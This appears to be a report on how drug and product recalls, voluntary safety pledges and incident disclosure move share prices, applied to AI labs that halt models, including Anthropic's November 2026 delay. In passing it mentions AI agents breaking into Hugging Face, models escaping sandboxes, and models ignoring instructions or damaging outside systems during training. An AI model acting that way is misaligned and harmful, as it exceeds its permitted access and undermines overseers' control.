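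Having many products limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Johnson & Johnson lost 11% of its value, or about $10 billion, after it withdrew the heartburn drug Propulsid in 2000, although some of that fall may reflect other news. Pfizer's withdrawal of the sickle cell drug Oxbryta in September 2024 is a less useful comparison because the drug brought in less than 1% of Pfizer's revenue. Even the effect of losing all its sales would be hard to distinguish from the share price's normal daily movement. Frontier labs have only a handful of models, which makes them more like Sarepta than Pfizer, although a lab that postpones its next model can still sell its current one.

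Lawsuits over a product with small sales can still cost a company billions. Pondimin and Redux had combined sales of about $305 million a year when American Home Products, later renamed Wyeth, withdrew them in 1997. The company estimated the one-off cost of the withdrawal at $200 million to $300 million. By the end of 2004 it had paid $13.6 billion in legal fees and settlements, more than 40 times the drugs' annual sales. An AI lab that halts a model before release could still face claims from outsiders whose systems the model damaged during training.

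Investors also have to judge whether the company can fix the fault. Johnson & Johnson could change Tylenol's packaging, but Merck could not change the effect of Vioxx on the heart. Elevidys falls in between, because Sarepta hoped that extra treatment would protect the patients most at risk. For an AI lab, a hole in a sandbox is closer to the Tylenol case. After its September halt, OpenAI cut off internet access and restarted training. A tendency to ignore instructions could be harder to remove, particularly if it comes from training methods the lab uses for all its models. Analysts worried about a similar shared fault at Sarepta, because Elevidys used the same virus as the therapy in the third patient's trial.

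What a company knew beforehand tends to matter later, as it did for Merck, because the evidence is usually in private documents. Sarepta's silence came to light within two days, while Merck's internal warnings took years to reach a jury. AI labs keep similar records, such as test results, incident reports and staff messages. Investors who accept a halt as prompt and cautious could judge it very differently if those records later showed the lab had known about the hazard for months.

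## Do rivals gain or lose when a competitor pulls a product?

Rival drug makers' shares rose in the days after a company withdrew a drug, according to Ahmed and colleagues. But after a wave of toy recalls in 2007, toy makers that had recalled nothing sold about a quarter fewer preschool toys at Christmas. Economists explain such differences by two opposing effects. Rivals gain when customers or opportunities move to them (the competitive effect), and lose when people take bad news about one firm as news about the whole industry (the contagion effect).

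Both effects often happen at once, and rivals' share prices show only their net effect. Suppose a company that pulls a product has four rivals, each worth $100 billion. Investors decide that all products of this kind are riskier than they had thought, which lowers each rival's value by $3 billion. They also expect the company to lose customers worth $12 billion, mostly to the rival with the most similar product.

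| $ billion | Contagion effect | Competitive effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A, almost the same product | −3 | +8 | +5 |
| Rival B, a similar product | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Rival C, a different product | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Rival D, a different product | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| All four | −12 | +12 | 0 |

Some rivals' gains can cancel out others' losses, leaving the average share-price change at zero even though investors have revalued every company. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide for researchers, therefore recommends separating the rivals likely to gain from those likely to lose before averaging. It also suggests checking whether trading volume and volatility rose, since either can show that investors reacted even when the average price did not move.

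The closest rival may also suffer the most contagion, so real cases are less clear-cut than the table. After criminals stole customer data from the American retailer Target in 2013, about 168 other retailers lost value, and those most like Target lost more.

### When each effect is stronger

The classic evidence comes from bankruptcies. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, measured how a company's bankruptcy announcement affected the combined share value of its competitors. That value fell by 1% on average, so contagion outweighed the benefit of a weakened rival. But competitors gained in industries that were dominated by a few large companies and had little debt, by about 2.2% according to EventStudyTools.

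Competitors benefit from being in a concentrated industry because fewer of them share the failed company's customers, and they may be able to raise their prices. Debt magnifies their shareholders' losses because shareholders absorb losses before lenders do. When bad news takes 2% off the value of a $100 billion business, its shareholders lose 2% if it has no debt, but 10% if it owes $80 billion. Competitors also lost more in industries where their shares usually moved closely with the bankrupt company's, probably because investors thought the same problems affected both.

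Later studies support the idea that concentration matters. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines gained value when a competitor went bankrupt, while surviving railroads lost value, and attributed the difference to market structure. Lenders seem to reason similarly. Companies pay more for loans around the time of a rival's bankruptcy, but *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that the increase is smaller in concentrated industries.

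Only a few labs compete at the frontier of AI, which should favour a competitive effect, where rivals gain. But these labs build similar models in similar ways, which should favour contagion, where rivals lose. Rivals also have less to gain from a halt than from a bankruptcy, because the lab that halts its model stays in business.

Studies of recalls disagree about whether rivals gain or lose. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 American recalls between 1990 and 2014 and found that rivals' shares rose in the short term. EventStudyTools describes more recent studies in which rivals lost value on average, although they could gain if the hazard was severe or the recalling company had been slow to act.

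The recalling company's reputation also matters. Liu and Varki (2021), in *The spillover effect of product recalls on competitors' market value*, found that when a carmaker known for reliability recalled cars, its competitors lost market value. The loss was smaller for competitors that were also known for reliability. When a careful company finds a defect, investors have reason to suspect that less careful companies have missed the same one.

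### Lost trust or new rules?

Rivals can lose market value without losing customers. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied reports of dangerous side effects that came out shortly before the United States tightened its drug-testing rules in 1962. The reports lowered the share prices of the drugs' makers and of the industry as a whole. Investors may have feared that doctors and patients would lose trust in other drugs, or that the government would make new drugs more expensive to test.

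Dranove and Olsen found three pieces of evidence for the second explanation. Sales of other drugs did not fall. European drug makers that did little business in the United States, and so would be little affected by American rules, did not lose value. In the 1970s and 1980s, when the stricter rules were already in force, drug recalls lowered the value of only the companies that made the recalled drugs.

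The most important evidence is that rivals' sales held up in the early 1960s while their shares fell. A loss of trust confined to American patients would also have spared European companies, and by the 1970s investors may have learned that one dangerous drug is little reason to doubt others. But neither possibility explains why shares fell when sales did not. Investors could have expected sales to fall later, but new rules are the simpler explanation.

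Later safety warnings seem to have had similarly narrow effects. Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug* quotes a study of FDA advisories, which found that the targeted companies' shares fell by an average of 3% in three days. The study found no changes among substitute drugs that the advisory did not cover.

New rules can also follow quickly. In *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain put Johnson & Johnson's loss at about 29% of its market value, nearly twice Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate. Other companies in the industry also lost a significant amount. The poisonings led to strict packaging rules for over-the-counter drugs, so competitors had to pay for new packaging too.

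### What customers do

Sales figures help to separate the effect of lost trust from that of expected rules. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied the American toy recalls of 2007. Just over half of the recalls involved lead, and 95% involved toys made in China. The researchers estimated monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from the purchases of a panel of more than three million consumers. Because about half of all toy sales come at Christmas, they compared sales in the last three months of each year instead of the days around each recall.

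Companies that had recalled nothing sold about 25% fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005, according to a 2009 version of the study. Companies that had recalled a particular type of toy sold roughly 30% less of that type, on top of the general fall. Their other toys did no worse than those of companies without recalls, perhaps because many parents did not know which company made which toy.

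The recalls may not have caused all of the general fall, since the study had no comparison group of preschool toys that the news could not have affected. A household survey found that spending on toys and games rose that Christmas, so some parents may have bought fewer but more expensive toys. A general slump in spending is an unlikely explanation, because book sales were flat and video game sales rose strongly.

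Polls only partly predicted what parents would do. In October 2007, 33% of American adults said they would buy fewer toys that season because of the recalls, and 45% said they would avoid toys from China. But the share of preschool toys made outside China did not rise. Parents had few of those toys to choose from, so many who distrusted Chinese toys may have bought them anyway.

Two of the recalls suggest that contagion depends on how similar the products are. RC2 recalled 1.7 million Thomas the Tank Engine trains and accessories because of lead paint. That Christmas, after adjusting for sales earlier in the year, other companies sold 43% fewer Thomas vehicles and 21% fewer toys that were neither vehicles nor Thomas products. Mattel recalled 967,000 toys for the same reason, including Dora the Explorer figures, but other companies then sold over 40% more Dora products.

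Freedman and colleagues point out that most Thomas toys are trains or train accessories, so parents could easily suspect them all or forget which ones the recall covered. The other Dora products included umbrellas and a toy kitchen, which parents would not confuse with a painted figure. Parents who wanted a Dora product could buy one of those instead.

Online discussion can also spread suspicion to rivals. Borah and Tellis's *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (2016) tracked what people wrote about 48 car models during a series of recalls. The study covered Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler, using more than 1,000 websites over 18 months, according to the University of Washington's *Social media amplifies damage of product recalls to firms' rivals, too* (2015). Borah and Tellis then used vector autoregression, a statistical method that estimates how each data series depends on its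 own recent values and those of the others.

Complaints about one car model led to more complaints about others, including those of companies with no recall. This "perverse halo", as Borah and Tellis call it, was strongest between brands from the same country, and a dominant brand affected smaller brands more than they affected it. Online discussion multiplied the damage recalls did to sales by about 4.5. But the effect on rivals' share prices was tiny. A company with no recall lost an average of $7.3 million in market value over six days, about 0.02% of the value of a $30 billion carmaker. Chrysler, the only American brand of the four, gained sales and market value after Toyota's recalls, at least temporarily.

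Giannetti and Srinivasan (2021), in *The cloud and its silver lining*, reached the opposite conclusion about brands from the same country. They analysed monthly American sales of 124 car models between 2006 and 2015 and found that a model sold better after other companies from its own country recalled cars, and worse after its own brand did. They suggest that buyers who rule out one Japanese car look for another with similar strengths. When sales of the Toyota Camry fell by 20% in 2010, for example, the Honda Accord outsold it.

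The two results may be compatible. Borah and Tellis measured the harm that online complaints did to rivals, which is only one way a recall can affect them. Honda could lose some sales to these complaints and still gain more from former Toyota customers. Giannetti and Srinivasan also excluded any model recalled in the past year, so they studied the cars that worried buyers were most likely to choose.

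*How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending* (Fang, Astvansh and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gain for rivals after Volkswagen recalled the New Sagitar in China in October 2014. It compared 62 competing models before and after the recall, across 308 regions and 31 weeks, and estimated that the recall raised their sales by an average of 35.3%. That seems too large to come only from buyers switching away from the Sagitar. If the Sagitar had sold as many cars as the average competitor, the combined gain would have been about 22 times the Sagitar's total sales. The estimate may include a general rise in demand towards the end of the year.

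### How competitors change their marketing

Competitors' advertising can affect how much they gain. After the Sagitar recall, the makers of competing models cut their advertising by half on average. They spent 25% more on ads about price but 71% less on ads about quality, apparently because they feared that quality ads would invite comparisons with the Sagitar. Fang and colleagues found that cutting back in this way helped the competitors' sales.

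Drawing attention to a competitor's fault can be particularly risky for a company that shares it. When Toyota recalled cars with sticking accelerator pedals in 2010, General Motors offered incentives to Toyota owners who switched. Some of the General Motors brands advertised most heavily at the time used the same pedal.

Drug companies tend to put more sales effort into the type of drug a competitor has recalled. Bala, Bhardwaj and Chintagunta (2017), in *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls*, used a game-theoretic model to show that this may be a mistake. In the model, a company sells two types of drug, and a competitor may have to recall a drug of one of these types, which would put doctors off all drugs of that type. The company can defend the type's reputation before it knows whether the recall will happen, and compete for the recalled drug's customers afterwards.

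The company's best strategy depends partly on how many doctors would keep prescribing that type of drug without any marketing, and on whether promoting its two drugs together saves money. If it does, Bala and colleagues find that the company should either increase or reduce its promotion of both after the recall. If promoting them together costs more, it may do best to stop promoting one entirely. This result is theoretical, so it does not show how many sales competitors win or lose.

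A recall may also give competitors a chance to get ahead technically. Stern found in *Product Recalls and New Product Development* that American medical device makers developed new products faster after a competitor's recall and more slowly after their own.

### Three predictions for AI

The effect of a halt on rival labs should depend on what outsiders think the lab has discovered.

| What outsiders conclude | Rivals' market value | Rivals' sales | Rivals most affected |
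|---|---|---|---|
| One model has a flaw | Rises | Rise slightly | Labs with the closest substitutes |
| All similar models share the flaw | Falls | Fall | Labs that use the same methods |
| A new rule is coming | Falls | Change little at first | Labs with the most business where the rule will apply |

Rivals should gain if the flaw, such as a mistake in one lab's sandbox, affects only one model. The gain will probably be small if the lab's existing products stay on sale, because customers have little reason to leave until the delay makes those products outdated. It should be larger if the lab withdraws a model that businesses already depend on.

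If all similar models share the flaw, for example because a widely used training method makes them tend to ignore instructions, rivals should lose value even if they have had no incidents of their own. Liu and Varki's results suggest that rivals would lose more if the lab that halted its model had a reputation for care. Most customers know little about how labs train their models, so they may become wary of all chatbots, as parents did of Thomas trains. A lab whose product is clearly different might gain, as the makers of other Dora products did.

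If investors think a halt makes regulation more likely, labs that would have to follow the new rule should lose value, however safe their own models are. A large lab might still gain if smaller competitors found the rule harder to afford. Labs that do little business in the country adopting the rule should be unaffected, or gain if it slows their competitors. Once the rule is in force, further halts should affect rivals much less, as happened with drug recalls in the 1970s and 1980s.

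Investors may draw more than one of these conclusions from the same halt. If rivals' shares fall, the rivals' sales and foreign labs' share prices can help show whether the cause is a shared flaw or an expected rule, as Dranove and Olsen's comparisons did for drugs. Rivals' shares could also fall because investors think the halted model is far more capable than anything the rivals have. The lab that halted it should then gain value, whereas it should lose value along with its rivals if they all share a flaw.

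## When are safety promises and disclosures dismissed as marketing?

A lab that halts a model at least loses time, whereas a company can promise to behave responsibly while giving up almost nothing. Outsiders therefore have good reason to treat such promises as advertising unless something makes them hard to fake. Voluntary environmental programmes are a useful test, because researchers have measured both how investors reacted when companies joined and whether the companies then polluted less.

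### Specific and vague promises

*Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) compared two American programmes. Companies in Climate Leaders, which the US Environmental Protection Agency started in 2002, had to measure their greenhouse gas emissions, set a target for cutting them over five to ten years and report their progress annually. Companies that endorsed the Ceres Principles, a ten-point code from a network of environmental and other public interest groups, made general promises of continuous improvement and evaluated themselves each year.

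| Announcement | Companies | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Joining Climate Leaders | 58 | −1.0% |
| Setting a Climate Leaders target | 16 | −1.1% |
| Endorsing the Ceres Principles | 19 | +0.5%, not significant |

Companies that joined Climate Leaders lost an average of about $3 billion in market value. Investors apparently expected them to spend money on cutting emissions without earning it back. Investors must have taken the promise seriously, since an empty promise would not have lowered the companies' value.

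The lack of a reaction to the Ceres Principles could mean that investors dismissed them, or that investors believed the companies but couldn't tell what the promise would cost. With only 19 companies, the study could also easily have missed a loss of 1%. The Ceres companies were much smaller than those in Climate Leaders, with an average market value of $13 billion compared with $93 billion, so the wording of the promise was not the only difference between the groups.

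The losses in the table exclude announcements from autumn 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile. Across both programmes, the average loss was 0.7% without those months and a statistically insignificant 0.2% with them. Excluding them is reasonable, but the result is less certain than it looks in the table.

Joining was also voluntary, and companies whose shareholders had less power over managers were more likely to join and lost more when they did. Investors may have been reacting partly to evidence that managers would put their own priorities ahead of profit. Losses were also larger at companies whose share price depended more on future growth, which is true of any frontier lab.

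Rivals' shares barely moved when a company joined Climate Leaders, but when a company announced a target, 13 of 15 groups of rivals lost value over three days. The average loss of 0.5% was not statistically significant, but investors may have thought that one company's precise promise made regulation of the whole industry more likely.

### Promises that nobody enforced

Investors' reactions show whether they believed a promise, but not whether they were right to. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined what companies did after joining Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, the decade when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

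Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, in a report that its chief executive signed. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

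King and Lenox used the EPA's records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. They therefore found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

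Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large improvements since joining, even though companies outside the programme were improving at least as fast. Similarly, if a lab reports fewer incidents since it adopted a safety policy, that is weak evidence that the policy works unless outsiders can compare the lab with others that have no such policy.

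An unenforced programme can fail if it attracts careless companies, which have the most to gain from a respectable label (adverse selection), or if companies make less effort once they have the label (moral hazard). King and Lenox found that members appeared to pollute more than non-members, which suggests adverse selection, though this may be partly because members reported their emissions more accurately. Their evidence of moral hazard is weaker, and they did not measure other possible benefits of the programme, such as fewer accidents.

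The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, could threaten its members more credibly than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program could. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest this helps explain why the institute was reportedly much more successful. They also note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely.

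By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its original codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### What an outside check adds

Green bonds allow a comparison between promises with and without outside verification. A company that issues a green bond borrows money, commits to spending it on environmental projects, and can choose to have the bond certified. Under the Climate Bonds Standard, a widely used set of rules, a certifier confirms before the sale that the projects qualify and afterwards that the company spent the money on them. A company that breaks the rules must report the breach within a month of discovering it, and can lose the certificate if it doesn't fix the problem.

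*Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) studied 384 green bond announcements between 2013 and 2018. The issuers' shares gained an average of 0.49% relative to the market from five trading days before the announcement to ten after. The gain was 0.71% for certified bonds and a statistically insignificant 0.27% for the rest. First-time issuers gained 0.80%, while the gain for repeat issuers was small and insignificant, as one would expect if investors had already learned about their plans.

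These comparisons are inconclusive. The gap between certified and uncertified bonds is 0.44 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +1.6, and Flammer cautions that the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. Companies also choose whether to seek certification, so those with better projects may be more likely to apply.

Flammer also found that green bond issuers cut their carbon emissions more than similar companies that issued ordinary bonds. In a companion paper, *Green Bonds*, Flammer found significant financial and environmental gains only for certified bonds, as one would expect if certification kept out companies that did not intend to keep their promises.

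Aswani and Rajgopal (2024) challenge both the financial and the environmental results in *Rethinking the Value and Emission Implications of Green Bonds*. About three-quarters of the American green bonds issued between 2013 and 2018 came from SolarCity, a solar company that became part of Tesla. Tesla's shares gained an average of 1.1% around these announcements, while other American issuers had no significant gain. Flammer counted all the bonds a company announced on the same day as one event, which would reduce but not necessarily remove SolarCity's influence on the average. Aswani and Rajgopal also found that issuers' emissions fell in the first year but were no lower after three years.

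The average green bond in Flammer's study was worth less than 1% of the issuer's assets, so even a successful project might hardly change the company's total emissions. *The Carbon Footprint of Green Bonds* (2026) suggests that earlier studies disagree partly because they measured whole companies. Similarly, one well-run safety project may be weak evidence of how the rest of a lab operates.

The theoretical case for outside checks is stronger than the evidence from green bonds. Suppose a lab promises to spend $1 billion on security before it resumes training, and gains $2 billion from looking careful. It can pay $0.1 billion for an audit and will lose $5 billion if the auditor catches it breaking the promise. The table shows the lab's expected gain from making the promise, based on these invented figures.

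| $ billion | Lab keeps its promise | Lab breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Audit catches 10% of broken promises | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Audit catches 30% of broken promises | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Audit catches 50% of broken promises | +0.9 | −0.6 |

Without an audit, the lab does best by making the promise and breaking it. An audit that catches 30% of broken promises gives it a reason to do the promised work. But a lab that cannot do the work, perhaps because it lacks the staff, still gains by making the promise. That lab does better to stay silent only if the audit catches more than 38% of broken promises, and only then can outsiders infer from the promise itself that a lab expects to keep it. The promise then meets Spence's condition for an informative signal, because a lab that will break it expects to lose more by making it than a lab that will keep it.

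A weak audit may therefore improve a lab's behaviour without making its promises much more informative. The result also depends on the penalty. If the lab would lose only $1 billion when caught, even a perfect audit would not stop it from making a promise it could not keep. According to Aswani and Rajgopal, critics of green bonds similarly complain that companies face little punishment for misusing the money.

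### When outsiders find the problem first

Companies also have to decide whether to reveal bad news that outsiders might discover anyway. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examined 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks no later than outsiders discovered them. In another 47 cases, the company knew about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until outsiders found it. The paper classed the other 86 attacks as immaterial, usually because the company said they had done no significant damage.

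| Average | Disclosed attacks | Withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return, one day before to three days after the news | −0.3% | −1.5% |
| Abnormal return, one day before to 30 days after the news | −0.7% | −3.6% |
| Severity, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Company's own estimate of the damage, as a share of its market value | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Over the longer period, companies that had withheld news of an attack lost 2.8 percentage points more than those that disclosed one. The withheld attacks also seem to have been worse, so investors punishing concealment probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The same selection problem complicates comparisons of early and late recalls.

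The companies' damage estimates differ by 1.2 percentage points, less than half of the difference in returns. Lost trust could explain some of the rest, but only 32 attacks have a damage estimate, too few to measure its effect reliably. The sample also excludes attacks that outsiders never discovered. If serious attacks are easier to discover, the withheld attacks in the study will be worse than the typical attack a company conceals.

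Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors had to be before managers would disclose an attack. If investors suspect that a company is hiding something, its share price will already be somewhat lower, so managers who want to support the price should disclose an attack only if doing so would lower the price by less than this discount. The researchers assumed that losses from disclosed attacks were spread evenly between zero and the discount, which would make the discount twice the average loss of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing that by the 3.56% average loss from withheld attacks implies that investors would have to see a 40% chance of a hidden attack. The estimate is rough, partly because the average loss from disclosed attacks was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

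Companies that withheld news of cyber-attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Companies often say that an attack was too minor to report, but *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that they probably stay silent because they fear lawsuits, which almost always follow disclosure.

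AI labs may find it even easier to keep quiet. Customers or criminals can reveal a data theft, and Hugging Face could have reported the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. But if a model disobeys its instructions entirely on the lab's own computers, only the lab may know. The incidents labs disclose could therefore be milder than those they keep secret.

### False claims about AI products

American regulators have acted against several companies for exaggerating what their AI could do, a practice lawyers call "AI washing". In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC did not fine the company.

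In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors made the purchases by hand. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests, the tool was 53% accurate on general text.

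In each case, investigators could compare the claim with test results or records of who did the work. They would find it much harder to prove that a lab that said it had paused for safety had actually paused because it was short of computing power. If regulators punish only claims they can disprove, they may encourage companies to make vaguer ones.

These cases concern what AI products can do, not how safe they are, and none involves a frontier lab. The studies of climate programmes, green bonds and cyberattacks do not cover labs' safety disclosures either, so they are only indirect evidence of how investors would react to one.

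### What makes a statement harder to dismiss

Four features seem to distinguish the statements that outsiders believe from those they discount. The table applies these features to promises an AI lab might make.

| Feature | Easy to dismiss | Harder to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checking | The lab assesses its own safeguards | An independent evaluator inspects them and publishes the results |
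| Cost | The lab promises work it had already planned | The lab gives up sales or postpones a launch |
| Specificity | "We will strengthen our security" | "No model in training will have internet access before 1 March" |
| Penalty for failure | The lab can quietly revise the promise | The lab loses a deposit or a certificate |

The studies cannot show how much each feature matters on its own, because the features tend to occur together. Climate Leaders required more specific promises than the Ceres Principles, and those promises probably cost more to keep. Certified green bonds involve an outside check, extra costs and the threat of losing the certificate.

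The features also depend on one another. An auditor cannot test a promise to "take safety seriously", and a penalty is of little use if nobody can tell when the lab has broken its promise. Specificity is therefore the natural place to start, and it is easy to add. But a specific promise can still be empty if only the lab checks whether it has been kept.

A lab that adds all four features should not expect its share price to rise. Investors seem to have sold shares in the companies that joined Climate Leaders because they believed them. A credible promise may help a lab more with customers, recruits or officials, who care about its conduct for reasons other than next year's profits.

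## How did share prices move when AI labs slowed or stopped?

Of the seven main halts, only Anthropic's pretraining delay of 30 November 2026 came from a lab whose own shares were trading. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% that day, but this is not clear evidence that investors approved of the decision. They were also reacting to other news about the company, and the shares were so volatile that a rise of this size was not very unusual.

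### Anthropic's gain on 30 November

Anthropic closed at $106.45, up 15.86% and its highest close since listing, as the South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The company's market value grew by about $190 billion to $1.42 trillion. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%. The market-adjusted model, the practical choice for such a new share, gives:

15.86% − 1.45% = 14.4%

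That is a gain of about $177 billion on the previous day's value. Using a different b would hardly change the abnormal return, because the index moved so little. If Anthropic normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the abnormal return would still be 13.0%.

To judge whether 14.4% is unusual, we need to know how much the share normally moved. The table gives its closing prices since listing, drawn from Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026), Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026), and the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网's *周五反弹扭转全周跌势 Anthropic单日涨11%收复发行价* (2026).

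| Date | Close | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day (offer price $83) |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| 23 November | $87.64 | −1.4% |
| 24 November | $73.85 to $82.79 | −15.7% to −5.5% |
| 25 November | $82.79 | 0% to +12.1% |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |

The range for 24 November runs from the week's lowest price to the next day's close, which was higher. Both limits come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news summary.

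The five daily changes before 30 November have a standard deviation of between 7.4% and 12.1%, depending on where the share closed on 24 November. The gain on the day of the announcement was therefore between 1.2 and 1.9 standard deviations. With only five days of data, a gain must be about 2.8 standard deviations, not the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level, so Anthropic would have had to beat the market by at least 21%. Even with the lower standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $80 billion to a gain of about $430 billion.

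Adjusting the earlier days for the market as well would probably lower the standard deviation a little, but not enough to change the result. Anthropic's share price did not reliably follow the market anyway. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that it fell on 23 November while the Nasdaq 100 was up almost 6%.

The share price had also fallen by as much as 13% during trading on 24 November, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. Commentators blamed worries about interest rates, or Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which might mean stronger support for free rival models.

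Anthropic's share price was volatile partly because few of its shares were available to trade. The company sold about 976 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion, and insiders were free to sell up to 315 million more from the first day. Together these shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. On 30 November investors traded 335.5 million shares, 2.3 times as many as in the previous session. The $190 billion gain comes from applying the price set by trading in this small part of the company to all of its shares.

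### Other reasons for the gain

Other news about Anthropic came out the same day as the delay. Over the weekend, people in the industry had spread rumours that the company had used AI to defeat widely used encryption, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. On Monday, Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

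The order of events helps a little. The table uses prices from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026) and two timed headlines from the Chinese portal 东方财富网, *Anthropic计划就后量子加密的安全问题发布一项公告* (2026) and *Anthropic股价尾盘涨幅扩大至17%* (2026).

| New York time | Event | Change since Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend | Encryption rumours spread | Market closed |
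| 9:30 a.m. | First trade, after Amodei's essay | +5.2%, to $96.63 |
| 9:54 a.m. | Headline about the encryption announcement appears in China | Not reported |
| By 1:27 p.m. | Trading continues | +11.4%, to $102.32 |
| 3:53 p.m. | Late trading | +17% |
| 4:00 p.m. | Close | +15.9%, to $106.45 |

Nolan put the early gain at roughly 7%, slightly more than the gain at the first trade. On either figure, more than half of the day's rise came after the market opened, and most of that probably came after the encryption report. Some investors may have needed hours to digest Amodei's essay of more than 4,000 words, so the later gains could still include a response to the delay, and the opening gain could include a response to the weekend's rumours. Minute-by-minute trading data would not fully separate the two responses.

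Other companies' shares provide better evidence that the encryption news mattered. Among computer security companies, Cloudflare rose 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%. A six-week delay at Anthropic doesn't obviously explain gains that large, but a newly discovered weakness in encryption does, because customers might spend more on protection. Companies tied to cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, mostly fell. Coinbase lost 2.9% and Strategy 2.5% on a day when the market rose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

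Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considered the encryption news the most important of several causes of the rise. By Monday evening Anthropic had published its results, which were modest, since established methods of attack were still faster at the key lengths now in use. If investors had bought the shares in the hope of a codebreaking breakthrough, the price should have dropped on Tuesday, but Tangermann (2026) noted in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that the shares were holding their gains that morning. This is only weak evidence against the encryption explanation, because Reuters and Wired had already described the discovery fairly accurately on Monday, and investors may have adjusted their hopes before the close.

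The two announcements could also have reinforced each other. An investor who hears on the same day that a lab may have broken an encryption standard and is delaying its next model might conclude that its technology is extraordinarily powerful. Either announcement alone might not have had that effect, so an analyst could not simply divide the gain between them.

Anthropic's shares were already recovering before Amodei announced the delay. They closed below the $83 offer price on 24 and 25 November, then rose 10.98% on 27 November. The Nasdaq rose 2.31% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), so Anthropic beat it by 8.7 percentage points. An event window that started one day before the announcement, as many do, would include this gain in the estimated effect of the delay.

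Investors had good reasons to buy a share that had fallen so far. Three investment firms had just set price targets of $120, $135 and $150. Funds that track the Nasdaq 100 might also have to buy Anthropic in December if the index added it. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, forecast on 30 November that the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year, citing the company's rapid revenue growth.

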